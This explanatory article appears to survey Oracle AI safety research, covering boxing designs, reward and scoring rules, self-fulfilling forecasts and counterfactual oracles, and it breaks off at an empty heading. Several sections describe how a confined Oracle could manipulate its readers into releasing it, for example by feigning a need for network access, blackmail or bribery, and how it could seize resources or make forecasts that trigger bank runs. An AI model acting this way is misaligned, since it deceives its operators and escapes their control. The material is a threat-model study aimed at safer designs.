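# Oracle AI and the search for safe questions to ask it

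## The Oracle AI: a confined system that only answers questions

An Oracle AI, or Oracle, is an artificial intelligence that its operators confine so that it affects the world only through its answers to questions. It has no robot arms and can send out only the text of its replies. People decide how to act on its answers. The idea comes from the study of how humans might control an AI much more capable than themselves, and nobody has yet built an Oracle that capable.

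A confined Oracle can still influence the outside world through its answers. Researchers have therefore had to consider which questions are safe to ask and how to score the answers, as well as how securely to confine the system. Much of this work is by Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He and Xavier O'Rourke proposed two designs for safer Oracles, and in 2019 he offered members of the public $1,000 for good questions to ask them.

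### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the same institute, compared the Oracle with two other types of AI in his book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014) gives his definitions in *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-term.

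An oracle asked how to prevent malaria would print the design of a vaccine and do nothing more. A genie told to prevent malaria would make and distribute the vaccine, then wait for another instruction. A sovereign whose goals included human health might start on malaria without being told to, then move on to its next priority. By the same definitions, a pocket calculator is a very narrow oracle, far better than any human at the one kind of question it takes. A present-day AI agent that runs code and sends messages at a user's request is closer to a genie.

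The three types differ less in power than they seem to. According to Grace's summary of the chapter, each could more or less do the work of the others, and anyone able to build a good oracle could probably also build a generally capable AI. For example, an oracle that can design a vaccine can also design a genie if someone asks for one. Bostrom also did not think it was obvious how the types rank in safety. Even an oracle that works exactly as intended gives great power to whoever is allowed to question it, and that person may misuse it.

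### Why answering questions looked like the easier goal

*Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this debate took place, credits Bostrom with the name. He gave an early statement of his reasons in *Re: Passive AI*, an email to a mailing list in December 2005. The rival proposal at the time was to build an AI that would remake the world according to "humanity's extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Bostrom suspected that "answer questions, within certain simple limits" would be much easier to write down as a goal. His example was an instruction to find the most accurate answer possible within 5 seconds, using only certain circuits and sources of information, and to print it on 10 pages. People could then ask for a cancer drug, or for advice on how to build more ambitious AI safely, before committing to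 anything irreversible. He said he had no settled opinion on the matter.

A second argument is based on disagreement between people. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to a longer 2012 paper by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, considers libertarians, communists, Kantians, religious groups, neo-Nazis and others. If any of these groups built an AI to act freely in the world, they would consider it safe only if it held most of their own values. But they would all agree that a safe Oracle is an AI that stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper frames this difference using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest complete description of a thing. The values of a whole political or religious movement need a much longer description than the Oracle's job, so a safe Oracle should be many orders of magnitude easier to build than a safe AI that acts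 freely, though the figure is not meant to be taken too literally.

The argument has some force but is narrower than it appears. The groups agree about what they want from their own Oracle, but presumably not about which questions other groups may ask theirs. The short description also includes the word "accurately", which itself needs a long description.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, raised a more basic objection in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He argued that a system that reliably finds good answers to hard questions must be searching for them with great power, because only a tiny fraction of possible strings of text are good answers. It must also choose what to learn and how to reason. People who propose an Oracle often suppose that it would need no goals because it would "just answer", but whether or not the search counts as a goal, it does not automatically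 take account of anything its target leaves out. Yudkowsky concluded that "do nothing except answer the programmers' questions, in the sense they meant" is itself hard to specify, so the simple-looking proposal contains much of the difficulty it was supposed to avoid, though he did not claim that an Oracle was impossible.

### The 2012 architecture

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave the proposal its fullest early treatment in *Thinking inside the box*. They did not know how anyone would build such an AI, so they assumed only a few features of its layout. They assumed that the Oracle has a bounded physical substrate, meaning that it runs on hardware in a definite region of space, such as one computer in one room, because otherwise there would be nothing definite to confine. They also assumed that operators can reset the Oracle to an earlier state and that its background knowledge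 is in a read-only store.

The last two features work together. Wiping out everything the system knew about chemistry or history would be a serious drawback of a reset, but a separate store survives it. Because the store is read-only, the Oracle cannot leave notes there for a later run of itself. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a reset after each run prevents certain kinds of long-term plan from forming.

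The companion paper suggests surrounding the hardware with several physical barriers, including a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), inert gas, a ring of explosives that a human gatekeeper can detonate, and a concrete bunker. It recommends crude barriers over sophisticated ones because an AI might conceivably defeat a sophisticated electronic lock by blinking a light, but could not knock down a wall without a body.

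No box isolates a system completely. Yudkowsky pointed out that a spinning hard drive exerts a gravitational pull on objects outside the room, so any running machine would break a rule that it must have no effect beyond its answers. In practice, the operators need the stray effects to be useless to the system, which is a weaker and vaguer condition. Most later work on Oracles sets this problem aside and assumes that the box works.

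Even if it does, the operators must still tell the Oracle what counts as a good answer, and accuracy is not enough. Suppose someone asks the Oracle to forecast an election, and it replies with a list of atoms and their future positions. The list could be entirely correct. It could even be more accurate than the winner's name, since it would determine who won along with everything else about the day. But it would be useless to the person who asked, who wants a short statement in terms that people care about, such as candidates and votes, with nearly everything else left out. To leave out the right things, the Oracle needs some account of what matters to its readers, and Oracles were meant to avoid the need for this kind of specification.

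Accuracy is easier to specify for narrower questions. The answer to "What will this company's share price be in three months?" is a single number, which a simple program can compare with the real price three months later. There is no such check for "What should the company do?" Some questions are therefore better suited to an Oracle than others, even before considering how the answers might affect their readers.

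### Reward, episodes and bits

The later designs score the Oracle's answer with a number called the *reward*, and they assume that the Oracle tries to make this number as large as possible. The reward is still uncertain when the Oracle chooses its answer, so the Oracle maximizes the *expected reward*, which is the average of the possible rewards, each weighted by its probability.

Suppose a grain merchant asks whether the price of wheat will be higher in three months than it is today. The Oracle may answer only "yes" or "no". It gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the Oracle estimates a 70 per cent chance of a higher price, the expected reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", so it answers "yes".

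An *episode* is one run of the Oracle, from the question to the final reward. In the wheat example, it lasts three months. The designs require that the Oracle's goal not extend beyond the current episode, so that it never gives up reward now for a better position later. A reset does not ensure this, because it clears the Oracle's memory without limiting its goal. An Oracle with no memory of earlier questions could still, in principle, choose its answers to bring about some distant result.

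A *bit* measures how much an answer can convey. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, such as the merchant's "yes" or "no", and each further bit doubles the number, so 5 bits distinguish 32 possible answers and 10 bits distinguish 1,024. Bostrom's 10 printed pages, at 3,000 characters a page and 8 bits a character, come to 240,000 bits. That leaves ample room for a description of a cancer drug and for a lot of other content that nobody requested.

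### One question, start to finish

The wheat calculation ignored the effect that the Oracle's answer could have on the price. In the basic arrangement, the merchant asks the question, the Oracle chooses its answer, and people read the answer and act on it. Someone scores the answer and closes the episode only after the price three months on is known. The answer can therefore change the price that determines its score.

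Suppose the answer is published and the whole grain trade trusts it. If the answer is "yes", millers buy early and push the price up, which raises the chance of a higher price from 70 to 80 per cent. If it is "no", they delay buying, the market weakens, and the chance that the price fails to rise is 90 per cent. The expected reward is then 0.8 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no". An Oracle that maximises expected reward therefore answers "no", although the price would probably have risen without its intervention. The answer will probably prove correct, so the Oracle will appear reliable in the merchant's records.

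In this story, the Oracle stayed in its box and sent one bit through the channel its operators had provided, yet it still moved the price of wheat. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from the premise that even a perfectly boxed AI can affect the world through its answers. They also assume the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, because a method that is safe in the hardest case should be safe in easier ones. One of their designs rewards the Oracle only when nobody has read the answer, and the other restricts it to a short list of replies.

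A different question can remove the problem without any change to the Oracle. If it is asked for the two prime factors of 8,051 and can return only two numbers, the correct answer is 83 and 97, no matter who reads it or what they do next, and anyone can check it by multiplication. The Oracle gains nothing by considering its audience. Most questions people would want to ask are riskier than this one but less risky than the wheat market question, and some are much riskier than both. Michael Wilson, whose message Bostrom was answering in 2005, thought requests for a plan of action were especially dangerous, because the person who carries out the plan acts on the world for the Oracle, which its confinement was meant to prevent. Bostrom accepted that someone would have to limit the right to ask. He expected a wise asker to use the Oracle to make later steps safer, but he left open who should choose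 the asker.

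## How an answer can cause harm

The wheat Oracle caused harm because its forecast influenced what it was forecasting. An answer can also do harm by persuading its reader to do something unwise, by revealing a dangerous truth, or by serving an owner with bad intentions. While working out an answer, an Oracle might also seize resources to become more certain of it. Only some of these harms require the Oracle to be trying to deceive someone.

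### Manipulation and the answer that opens the box

Manipulation means choosing an answer for its effect on the reader rather than its accuracy. Suppose a hospital asks an Oracle why patients on one ward keep dying. The Oracle has identified the cause but replies that it cannot be sure without a direct connection to the hospital's computers. The staff want to save the patients, so they connect it. Armstrong and O'Rourke list other ways an Oracle could get people to release it, including feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, and answers that subtly change the world until someone does. They think very weak manipulative Oracles already exist, in the form of news programs that show users stories supporting what they already believe.

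An Oracle designed to maximize its reward could use its answers to try to escape its box, even if nobody gave it a desire for freedom. Once outside, it might take control of whatever produces the reward, and no honest answer could earn more than that.

Armstrong and O'Rourke model this as a small decision problem. A human has just asked the Oracle a question, and it can choose one of the ordinary outputs o₁, …, oₙ or another output, e. Each ordinary output ends the episode with some reward. Choosing e eventually leads to the Oracle's release and earns the highest reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the best honest answer might earn 0.9 and e would earn 1, so the Oracle chooses e. It would still choose e if the honest answer earned 0.999, because in this problem e carries no penalty and is certain to work.

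This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, which is useful because nobody knows how capable future systems will be or how easily they could persuade people. Anyone who accepts it can stop estimating either and look for a design that makes e worthless or removes it from the list of outputs.

The assumption does not establish that any real Oracle has such an output available. The evidence from people is thin. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention in a footnote that the Oracle player succeeded surprisingly often in informal role-playing games where one person plays the Oracle and tries to talk another into releasing it. A real Oracle would also have to gamble if a failed attempt earned nothing. If the honest answer earned 0.9, an attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 90 per cent. But an answer can be both accurate and manipulative. If the Oracle can word a correct answer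 so that it also wins the reader's trust, and still earns 0.9 when the manipulation fails, then any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

A second gap is that the decision problem classes every output other than e as harmless, including a working recipe for a poison or a forecast that starts a bank run. Proving that an Oracle never chooses e therefore rules out escape but none of the other harms.

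### How persuasive AI systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on persuasion, from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control chat about something unpolitical, and did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

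The human side included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters, and 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public. Forty-three debaters then came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

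The gap did close when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, its advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of under two points either way. The number of checkable factual claims it made in each conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of *accurate* claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell when their partner's claims were false. Earlier results are mostly consistent with this. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a 2025 study by Hackenburg's group found that factual richness mattered more than the size of the model or tailoring messages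 to the individual, although another group had found tailored messages significantly more persuasive.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with a control chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. When the researchers followed up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations.

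These results are hard to apply to a confined Oracle. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AI systems to persuade, so the results are not evidence about whether an Oracle would try to. The participants were strangers with little at stake, and a gatekeeper who has been warned about manipulation may be harder to persuade. Giving 21 pence to a children's charity is also a much smaller step than letting an Oracle out of confinement. However, an Oracle may need to persuade only one reader once to escape, so the fading of the effects is not very reassuring.

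The result about speed is more useful to a designer because it suggests that shorter answers are safer. But the slowed AI, using about 350 words per conversation, was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points. That is far shorter than Bostrom's ten printed pages, though far longer than "yes" or "no".

### Chess advice as a test

A more direct test would put people in the position of an Oracle's reader, with a much cleverer adviser that may be working against them. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, including Armstrong, 2020) proposed building such a test from chess programs, which already play far better than any human.

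In one plan, a chess player gets advice from a single oracle before every move. The oracle may be friendly and want the player to win, or "anti-aligned" and want the player to lose. The player knows the odds of each but not which oracle is giving the advice, and the odds are bad enough that always ignoring the advice would be better than always following it. The question is whether the player can do better than ignoring it.

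The anti-aligned oracle cannot suggest terrible moves, because the player would notice and stop listening. It has to steer the game towards positions where a move looks good but turns out to be bad several moves later. To do this, it has to understand how humans see a chessboard as well as chess itself. The friendly oracle's best moves sometimes look strange to people, and it cannot prove its good intentions by anything it says, because the other oracle can say the same things. It may therefore have to recommend moves that look strong to the player, even if better ones are available.

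Miller and colleagues wanted to train AI systems as the oracles, the player and the opponent first, since training takes millions of games, and then replace the AI player with humans. They hoped to learn how likely an oracle must be to be friendly before its advice is worth hearing. A cut-off of 40 per cent, below which the player ignores the oracle, would be worse news for Oracles in general than a cut-off of 20 per cent. They also saw that they would learn nothing from some situations. If a prize is behind one of ten doors and the player has no idea which, it makes sense to follow any adviser with more than a 10 per cent chance of being honest, without judging the advice. Much the same is true for a player in a hopeless chess position.

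Their paper was a proposal and had no results. A small later trial, *Deception Chess*, used human advisers in place of machines. A player named Alex played against the chess program Komodo 12 with the help of three stronger players. He knew that some of them were lying to him, and two were. They discussed every move in a group chat for about two and a half hours, and Alex won. Asked afterwards who had been honest, he gave Aphyer, one of the liars, a 70 per cent chance of being the honest one.

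Alex judged the moves rather than the advisers. He found it much easier to tell whether a suggested move was good than to think of one himself, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to use advice from an untrusted source. But the game was a weak test, because the advisers were only moderately better than Alex, and the program played so badly that Aphyer, who was building trust for a later betrayal, never got the chance to carry it out. Aphyer once invented a worry that Alex's queen might get trapped, to put him off what seemed to be the best move. Computer analysis later showed that the queen could have been trapped, so the lie saved Alex from a possibly decisive mistake.

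The organiser arranged only two games. A spin-off, *AI debate*, invited weaker players to judge written arguments between two imaginary chess AIs. *AI Deception* (2023) describes an experiment with real software, in which Banovic and colleagues found that people deferred to a confident but untrustworthy chess AI even when they also had advice from a trustworthy one.

### Predictions that make themselves true

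A self-confirming prediction comes true because people read it and act on it. Suppose a newspaper asks an Oracle what share of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money this week, and prints the answer. If the printed figure is 10 per cent or less, the depositors stay calm and 2 per cent withdraw for ordinary reasons. If it is higher, 90 per cent rush to withdraw before everyone else does.

Only forecasts of 2 per cent and 90 per cent then turn out to be exactly right. An Oracle scored only on accuracy gets full marks for either, so its reward gives it no reason to prefer an ordinary week to the collapse of the bank. It could forecast the collapse, and so help cause it, without being hostile or wanting anything from the depositors.

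Mathematicians call forecasts like these fixed points. If f(p) is the percentage of depositors who withdraw after the newspaper prints the forecast p, a fixed point is a value where f(p) = p. There are two here, because f(2) = 2 and f(90) = 90. If people's reactions change gradually with the forecast, without jumps, there must be at least one fixed point. If reactions jump, there may be none. For example, if drivers avoid a road when the forecast is for heavy traffic and crowd onto it when the forecast is for light traffic, both forecasts are wrong. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the problem, which is much older than AI, to work on economic forecasting by Morgenstern in 1928 and Merton in 1948.

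Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When a model's predictions become less accurate, the usual response is to retrain it on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining settles on a single model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model has only a small effect on the world. This model, which they call *performatively stable*, is the best fit to the data that result from its own use, so retraining it again leaves it unchanged.

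The depositors react too abruptly to meet those conditions, but the process is easy to follow in their case. If the first forecast is 20 per cent, 90 per cent of depositors withdraw. The retrained model then forecasts 90 per cent, 90 per cent withdraw again, and further retraining leaves the forecast unchanged. If the first forecast had been 5 per cent, the process would have settled at 2 per cent.

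A system could also arrive at self-fulfilling forecasts by reasoning, without any retraining. Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is about a prediction machine, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes how such a machine might go wrong. It drafts a forecast X, works out that publishing X would cause X′ to happen, and changes the forecast to X′. But publishing X′ would cause something else, so it keeps revising until it finds a forecast that would come true if published. The machine does this only to make its forecast consistent, and withholding information about its own existence would not reliably prevent it.

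An Oracle that maximises its reward can even choose a forecast that isn't accurate. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For example, suppose their formula describes a coin that, left alone, lands heads 70 per cent of the time, but each point by which the forecast exceeds 50 raises the true chance by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 75 per cent is then exactly right, because 70 + 25/5 = 75. If the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, that forecast has an expected penalty of 0.1875. A forecast of 83 per cent raises the true chance to only about 77, so it is wrong by more than 6 points, but its expected penalty is lower, at about 0.183. A more lopsided coin is easier to predict, and here the gain from making it more lopsided outweighs the added penalty for exaggerating.

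Perdomo and colleagues call the forecast of 83 per cent *performatively optimal*. Squared error is normally a safe way to score an Oracle, because when the forecast has no effect on the outcome, the best forecast is the true probability. Once the Oracle can influence the result, however, squared error rewards it for exaggerating. Requiring a stable forecast instead does not fully solve the problem. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions have strong effects, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute. Its remedy is to guarantee stability across a mixture of models. Even where a stable forecast exists, it can be the one in which the bank collapses.

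### True answers and bad owners

An answer can be dangerous even when it is true, the Oracle has no ulterior motive, and publishing the answer does not affect whether it is true. Suppose a laboratory asks how a cattle disease could spread to humans, so that it can prepare a vaccine. An attacker could use a complete and honest answer to make the disease spread. No scoring rule based on accuracy can prevent this, because the answer would earn the full reward, and nobody can take the information back after publication.

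Limiting the length of an answer helps less than one might expect. A limit can keep an oracle from giving the full recipe for a poison, but even a one-bit answer can reveal that a recipe exists. If a would-be poisoner asks "Is there a way to make this poison with kitchen equipment?", they learn from a "yes" that a recipe is worth looking for.

When owners misuse an Oracle, the danger lies in what they intend to do with the answer. In *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, a LessWrong thread from 2012, one participant suggested asking how to start a business that makes a lot of money quickly without drawing attention to its founders' Oracle. The suggestion may have been innocent, but the question would suit anyone who wanted to use secret access to an Oracle to gain power over other people. Another participant objected to the thread's title because a question's safety also depends on the Oracle's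 design, its background knowledge, its containment and what people do with the answers.

The persuasion experiments are better evidence about this danger than about escape, because the AI systems in them followed their operators' instructions and influenced outsiders. An owner could do the same with a perfectly obedient Oracle, even if it never tried to escape, by asking it which message would win over a certain group of voters and then sending the message himself. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could shift to whoever has access to the most capable systems, or to the companies that build them and decide which positions they will argue for. They also think cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals, so power may not always become more concentrated.

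### The dispute over "1+1"

Participants in the 2012 thread also argued about whether even "What is 1+1?" is safe. One thought it obviously was, because knowing the answer isn't dangerous. Another asked what would happen if the question caused the Oracle to use as many resources as possible to look for an inconsistency in the Peano axioms, the basic rules from which mathematicians derive arithmetic.

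Choosing an easy question does not prevent disaster if the Oracle's only goal is to be right. An Oracle that is 99.9999 per cent sure of its answer can still raise its expected reward slightly by checking again. If it places no value on saving electricity, time or the matter it turns into computers, it has no reason to stop checking.

The first participant replied that nobody would build such a thing. A company selling an Oracle would expect other customers with other questions, so it would not let the machine use all available resources on the first question, and a reasonable Oracle would settle for an answer that was probably close to the best. This is a fair point about what a sensible company would want, but it doesn't show that the company would succeed in writing "reasonable" into the goal, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky had raised about Oracles in general.

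Another suggestion was to add to the question a requirement that the Oracle use no more than 100 kilowatt-hours of energy in total. Energy is never destroyed, so someone would have to define what counts as using it. The Oracle could also use its 100 kilowatt-hours to build a separate machine that does the work and reports back. The word "total" was meant to include that machine's energy, but any action, however small, eventually affects the movement of far more energy than the limit allows, and there is no clear line between such side effects and deliberate use. A limit on computation looks more promising, since programmers can often calculate in advance how many steps a search will take. This is close to Bostrom's 2005 proposal of a limit of five seconds on specified circuits.

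Containment, if it works, mostly prevents an Oracle from consuming the planet to check a sum such as 1+1. The Oracle has only the hardware its operators gave it and can keep checking only until its time runs out. It could get more only by asking for it in an answer, for instance by claiming that the question needs a computer ten times as large, and its operators would then face manipulation again. The danger therefore depends mostly on containment and on how the goal is written, and little on the choice of question.

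## The counterfactual Oracle: rewarded only when nobody reads the answer

An Oracle that manipulates its reader or makes a self-confirming prediction gains when someone reads the answer and acts in a way that raises its reward. A counterfactual Oracle should gain nothing this way, because its operators reward it only in rare episodes when no human sees the answer. *Three Oracle designs* (Armstrong, 2016) called an early version the "Counterfactually Unread Agent" and considered it safe as long as the humans involved follow the protocols, which are quite demanding.

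### One episode, with and without an erasure

Suppose the grain merchant again asks whether wheat will cost more in three months. The Oracle writes "yes" or "no" to a store that nobody can look into. A random device that the Oracle can't predict or influence then determines whether there will be an *erasure*, meaning that no human will see the answer. Suppose an erasure happens once in every 100 episodes on average.

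In the other 99 episodes, the operators set the Oracle's reward to 0, whatever its answer, and shut it down. The merchant reads the answer and trades on it only after the shutdown. The price three months later doesn't affect the Oracle's reward, because its episode is already over.

After an erasure, the merchant gets no answer, and the grain trade carries on without one. Three months later, an automatic system looks up the price and compares it with the stored answer. It gives the Oracle a reward of 1 or 0, as before, and the episode ends.

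The Oracle has to answer before the random draw, so it cannot prepare one answer for the merchant and another for the automatic system. The ordinary Oracle answered "no" because publishing that answer weakened the market. The counterfactual Oracle's choice depends only on the 70 per cent chance of a higher price when nobody reads the answer. Its expected reward is 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 for "yes" and 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 for "no", so it answers "yes". The merchant will usually read this answer, and it will still push up the price of wheat, but the Oracle did not choose it for that reason.

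### Why the best answer is an honest forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here E is the erasure, and I_E equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. F is the quantity the question is about, such as a company's profit next year. The Oracle's output is o, and S(F, o) is the score the automatic system gives o once the true value of F is known.

When the Oracle chooses o, it does not yet know F or whether there will be an erasure. Its expected reward is therefore

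P(E) × (expected S(F, o) given E) + (1 − P(E)) × 0

The second term is always zero. P(E), the probability of an erasure, is the same for every answer, because the random device works independently of the answer. The Oracle therefore gets the most reward by maximising its expected score given an erasure. If the answer o is erased, nobody reads it, so it cannot change F, and the Oracle faces an ordinary forecasting problem.

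The best forecast depends on the scoring method. The design uses a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true expectation. One such rule is squared error, S(F, o) = −(F − o)². Let m be the expectation of F given an erasure, meaning its average value when nobody reads the answer. The error F − o is then the sum of F − m and m − o. Squaring this sum and taking the average gives

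expected score = −(variance of F given E) − (m − o)²

The cross term disappears because F − m is zero on average. The Oracle cannot change the variance, which measures how uncertain F is when nobody reads the answer. Only the last term depends on o, and it is zero when o = m. The best answer is therefore m, the expectation of F given an erasure.

For example, suppose that without a published forecast a company has a 60 per cent chance of making a profit of 5 and a 40 per cent chance of making 10. The expectation is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. A forecast of 7 has an expected penalty of 6, compared with 7 for a forecast of 8 and 10 for a forecast of 5. If the operators used the size of the error as the penalty instead of its square, the best forecast would be 5, so they need to know the penalty rule to interpret the answer. For a yes-or-no question, they can count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so that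 m is the probability of "yes".

The formula also explains why squared error failed for the biased coin described earlier, where exaggerating the forecast reduced the variance. The Oracle cannot reduce the variance this way when its answer is erased.

The design depends on the reward really being zero when someone reads the answer. Armstrong's 2016 draft concluded that it could tolerate slight imperfections, but the rarer erasures are, the slighter these must be. Suppose erasures happen in 1 per cent of episodes and an honest answer would earn 0.9 after an erasure, so its expected reward is 0.009. A manipulative answer would earn nothing after an erasure, but it might persuade someone who reads it to break the rules and give the Oracle a reward of 1. Manipulation is worthwhile if the chance of this is above about 0.9 per cent. If erasures happen only once in 10,000 episodes, a chance of about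 1 in 11,000 is enough. If the Oracle can make a correct answer manipulative through its wording, any chance is enough, because it loses no reward after an erasure. This is a good reason to make it answer with a bare number.

### Incentive without ability

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) reaches the same result by a different method. A causal influence diagram has arrows running from causes to effects, with special symbols for an agent's decision and for the reward it tries to increase. The paper proves that an agent can have a reason to control some part of the world only if a chain of arrows leads from that part to the reward. For an ordinary Oracle, arrows lead from the answer to the state of the world and from there to the reward, so the Oracle has a reason to influence the world and a way to do it.

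They draw the counterfactual Oracle as two diagrams. In "read mode", people read the answer, but no arrow leads to the reward because the reward is always 0. In "reward mode", the state of the world affects the reward, but no arrow leads from the answer to the world because nobody reads the answer. The Oracle therefore can't influence the world when it has an incentive to do so. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) combines the two modes in a "twin network", which contains one copy of the world where people read the answer and another where they do not. Only the second copy has an arrow to the reward.

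The proof is only as reliable as the diagram it is based on. Everitt and colleagues mention that a player can make the Super Mario game environment run arbitrary code with the right sequence of moves, and a diagram of the game would probably leave out this way of affecting the machine. The Oracle's diagram would similarly be missing an arrow if the Oracle could tamper with the random device or the automatic judge.

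### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on 26 fictional companies. Each has an undisturbed profit, which it makes if nobody publishes a forecast. A published forecast partly fulfils itself, because a company that people expect to do well finds it easier to attract customers and investors. With a published forecast, the company makes 70 per cent of its undisturbed profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit.

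A small neural network was trained in two ways. As a counterfactual Oracle, it learned from the profits companies made when nobody saw its predictions, and as an ordinary predictor, it learned from the profits they made after its predictions were published.

For a company with an undisturbed profit of 6, the counterfactual Oracle learns to predict 6. If someone then publishes this prediction, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. The ordinary predictor keeps adjusting to profits that its own forecasts have changed. If it starts at 6, the profit is 7.8. Raising the forecast to 7.8 raises the profit to 8.88, and a forecast of 8.88 raises the profit to about 9.53. Each round closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap, and the forecast settles at 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. For any company in the model, the ordinary predictor's forecast settles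 75 per cent above the undisturbed profit.

Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted each version's error during training, measured against the undisturbed profit. The counterfactual Oracle's error falls almost to zero, while the ordinary predictor never settles on the undisturbed profits. If the error were measured against the profit after publication, the ranking would be reversed, because the ordinary predictor's forecast of 10.5 comes true exactly and the counterfactual Oracle's forecast of 6 does not. The experiment therefore shows that the counterfactual Oracle learns to predict the profit without publication, while the ordinary predictor learns to predict the profit with it.

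The experiment is also weak evidence about manipulation. Neither network plans ahead or has any representation of its readers, and the ordinary predictor drifts to 10.5 just by fitting its data. Anyone could have calculated both end points from the formula. The experiment confirms that training on unread answers removes this drift, but it does not test whether the design would hold against an Oracle looking for ways around it.

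### What erasures cost

The derivation works however rare erasures are, provided they sometimes happen. But it assumes the Oracle already knows how to forecast. A system that has to learn gets useful feedback only from erasures. A firm that asked one question every working day, with erasures in 1 per cent of episodes, would get two or three training examples a year. At 10 per cent it would get about 25, but would lose the same number of answers.

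The zeros can also mislead a learning system. Under squared error, a perfect forecast scores 0, so every answer that somebody reads gets the same reward as a perfect one. A program that treated these zeros as feedback would learn that nearly everything it had said was exactly right. The simplest remedy is to update the system only after an erasure. The operators could also train it on historical data first and use erasures only to keep it up to date. This would also help prevent a barely trained Oracle from producing a dangerous message by accident, which some might worry about. However, the chance of producing a persuasive plea for release at random is tiny, and nothing in the training makes it more likely.

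*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the "planning world", the imagined world that the system uses to work out its answer, so no real answer has to be erased. But if people read every real answer, the system never observes what happens when they don't. It has to infer this from other data, whereas real erasures provide direct evidence.

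People also have to keep their promises after an erasure. Suppose a city asks how high the river will rise in Friday's storm, and the random device orders an erasure. The officials now have a sealed answer that might save lives, and they have promised not to look at it. If the Oracle expects them to open it anyway, it no longer expects its answer to go unread after an erasure, so it again has reasons to manipulate them. The design also forbids asking a second Oracle, which would undermine the promise less directly. If erasures were rarer, officials would face this choice less often, but it would be just as hard.

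### Supervised learning on randomly chosen episodes

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), Wei Dai restates the design in ordinary machine learning terms. In supervised learning, a system gives an output for each example, and a program compares it with the correct answer, called the label. Here, the label is the real value of F, such as the company's actual profit, and an erasure means that the operators will use the current episode for training.

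Dai adds that the Oracle must have no influence on the label, so its output has to stay in a protected place until it is scored. People may still look at the question. The Oracle must also keep learning while in use, so that it can adapt when the world changes, and the operators must choose the training episodes at random after the Oracle has answered.

Machine learning systems are usually trained on labelled data collected before they are deployed. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how this data may become out of date or contain coincidental patterns that do not hold in use. The random choice addresses this problem. If any question might be a training question, and the system cannot tell which ones will be, then training questions cannot differ noticeably from the others. A system that does well on training questions should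 therefore do well on the rest.

Erasures also provide information that historical data cannot. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that many different policies can fit the same historical data equally well. One policy might predict what will happen, including the effects of its own answer, while another predicts what would happen if the answer had no effect. Both would score the same on old data that no answer had influenced. In the company example, an erasure would tell them apart, because the first policy would predict 10.5 and the unread result would be 6.

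### Objections about the judge and the trained system

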